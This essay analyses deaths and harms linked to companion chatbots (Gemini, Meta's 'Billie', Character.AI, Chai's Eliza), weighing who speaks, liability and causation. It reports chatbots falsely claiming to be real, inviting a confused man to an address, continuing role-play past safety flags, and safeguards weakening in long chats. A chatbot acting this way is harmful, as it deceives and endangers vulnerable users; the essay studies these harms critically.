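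So the same program apparently gave him two incompatible answers, and he had no way of telling which was in character. If the reminders came after the "No", they corrected it, but the story then resumed as before. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Chow that safeguards seem to grow more fragile the longer people talk, and noted that Google had made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent that August.

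Google's argument that this was fantasy is also a little hard to reconcile with its argument that the system kept offering him a hotline. The referrals suggest that the program's safeguards treated some of his messages as sincere. According to the complaint, there were 38 internal flags for sensitive queries, none of which led Google to restrict his account. Google could fairly reply that a cautious system offers help even when a user's messages look like fiction. But that would mean the system continued the fantasy when he might have been sincere.

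The case falls between two of the rival explanations. His question sounds like that of someone who had thought he might be in a game and was no longer sure, which is how losing a fiction would feel. The chatbot answered with a false claim. If the quotation is accurate, he lost the fiction partly because the product denied that there was one.

He was also going through a difficult divorce and faced a domestic battery charge, to which he had pleaded not guilty. IBTimes UK reports that he had no documented history of mental illness when he first opened Gemini. That is evidence against a long-standing condition, though an illness can begin at 36 or go undiagnosed.

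### Who claimed that Billie was real?

Julie's question about lying assumes that somebody told Bue something. It is surprisingly hard to say who.

Mallory reviews three kinds of argument for the answer "nobody". According to the first, words refer to things because speakers are linked to those things by the right chain of causes or social relations, and a program isn't. According to the second, to mean something is to want to get it across, and a program has no such wish. According to the third, speakers follow a convention only if they could have done otherwise, and the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that only someone who can choose to assert insincerely can assert sincerely. If any of these is right, "I'm REAL" was a row of marks that Bue read as English, and so neither a lie nor an honest mistake. Mallory applies the conclusion only to the chatbots of the time and allows that it might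 not hold for later systems.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* takes the other side, holding that what chatbots produce has meaning. But a sentence can have meaning without being an assertion, like the message in a fortune cookie, which nobody at the table vouches for.

The model is the next candidate. Shanahan and colleagues would say that a character makes the claim and the model plays the character, with no truer voice of its own. That describes the text well, but it leaves Julie with Billie as the speaker, who doesn't exist and can't be held responsible for anything.

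That leaves Meta. Companies do make claims through machines. When a recorded voice at a station announces the wrong platform, passengers blame the railway. But somebody at the railway chose that sentence, and no one at Meta chose "I'm REAL". Meta did choose to present a persona to the public, give her a friendly script and let her answer questions, which is closer to sending out a salesman without telling him what he may promise.

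In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher holds that an AI agent is accountable only within the fiction, so the people who develop and deploy it should make clear to users that it is a fictional individual. Fisher does not settle who, if anyone, is speaking when a chatbot produces a sentence, but the company has this duty either way.

Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument in the Gavalas case that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not a suitable target for product liability. The plaintiffs answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). Mallory's account would help them explain how meaningless text can do harm. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the start of a story about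 three bears. Nobody wrote the story, but a reader might still laugh or cry at it. Text that nobody means can likewise frighten a man or lead him to go to an airport.

Searle's account of fiction requires an author, which Walton's does not, and Character Technologies never named one. In Mallory's example, a banana can serve as Brutus's dagger, whatever the farmer had in mind, because people use it as one in a game. A company that relies on Walton because it can't name an author therefore has to show that the user was playing, and most of the evidence suggests that Bue was not.

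### What the chats caused

Sceptics about the chatbots' role have two good arguments that timing alone is weak evidence. First, unhappy people look for company, so a decline that runs alongside heavy use may have begun before it. Even the Gavalas family's lawyer gives the divorce as one reason the conversations with Gemini became intimate. Second, the sale of Character.AI covered 21 million accounts, and among that many people some will die by suicide whatever the app does, a few of them soon after using it.

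The content of the messages is stronger evidence. Sewell's last exchange was about going home to Daenerys, and coincidence doesn't explain that. At the least, the role-play had shaped how he thought about dying. It would take more evidence to show that it put him in more danger than he would have been in otherwise, and much more to show that he would have lived without it. In public argument, people describe all three claims as "cause" and tend to use evidence for the first to support the third.

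In Sewell's case, the chat log supports the modest claim about as strongly as a chat log can. The middle claim is likely. He had other troubles, but the published chats and journal repeatedly mention a place he knew only through the story. No evidence can show whether he would have lived without the chatbot, since a boy with the same unhappiness might have found something else to long for, or might have told someone.

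Pierre's case best supports the circumstances explanation. His troubles began long before Eliza, and it is still unclear whether he had a psychosis, though his widow and a psychiatrist who knew him believe he would have lived without the chatbot. One could reasonably conclude only that Eliza's messages made a bad situation worse. A firmer conclusion would require medical facts that the family has kept private, as was its right.

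Unlike the other two deaths, Bue's was an accident. Without the invitation and the address, he would have had nowhere to go that night, so the false claims helped cause his journey. They weren't the whole cause of his fall, since a real friend's invitation might have put the same frail man in the same dark car park. His confusion doesn't replace the false claims as an explanation, because it was the reason they worked on him. Telling a confused man that a woman is waiting for him is more dangerous than telling anyone else, and he had mentioned his confusion in the chat.

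Voinea and colleagues try to judge responsibility without this precision. Under their deliberately minimal standard, a company is responsible for harm to which its product contributes if a reasonably prudent company could have foreseen that kind of harm and taken steps against it. Novelists mostly escape responsibility because, unlike chatbot companies, they can't watch their audience or change their work once it is out. The companies didn't need to predict Pierre's case to know that some users would form attachments and that some of those users would be in despair. Voinea and colleagues think it may be right to withdraw the product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them.

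This argument is persuasive about what companies ought to do, and Chai showed that it met the control condition when it produced a new crisis warning within days of seeing a newspaper's screenshot. But the argument doesn't settle whether the companies caused the deaths. A company can be reckless with all its users and still not be responsible for a particular death, if its carelessness didn't contribute to it.

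A better answer would need, among other things, a comparison between separate groups of users, as in Chai's A/B test, because that is the best way to distinguish a product's effect from the troubles people bring to it. Deaths are too rare for such a test to detect a difference, but Chai could have counted messages about suicide in each group with little extra work. A higher count might only mean that an engaging chatbot got people to talk about despair they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Follow-up questions to users in both groups could have helped show whether the chatbot had increased their despair or only led them to express it.
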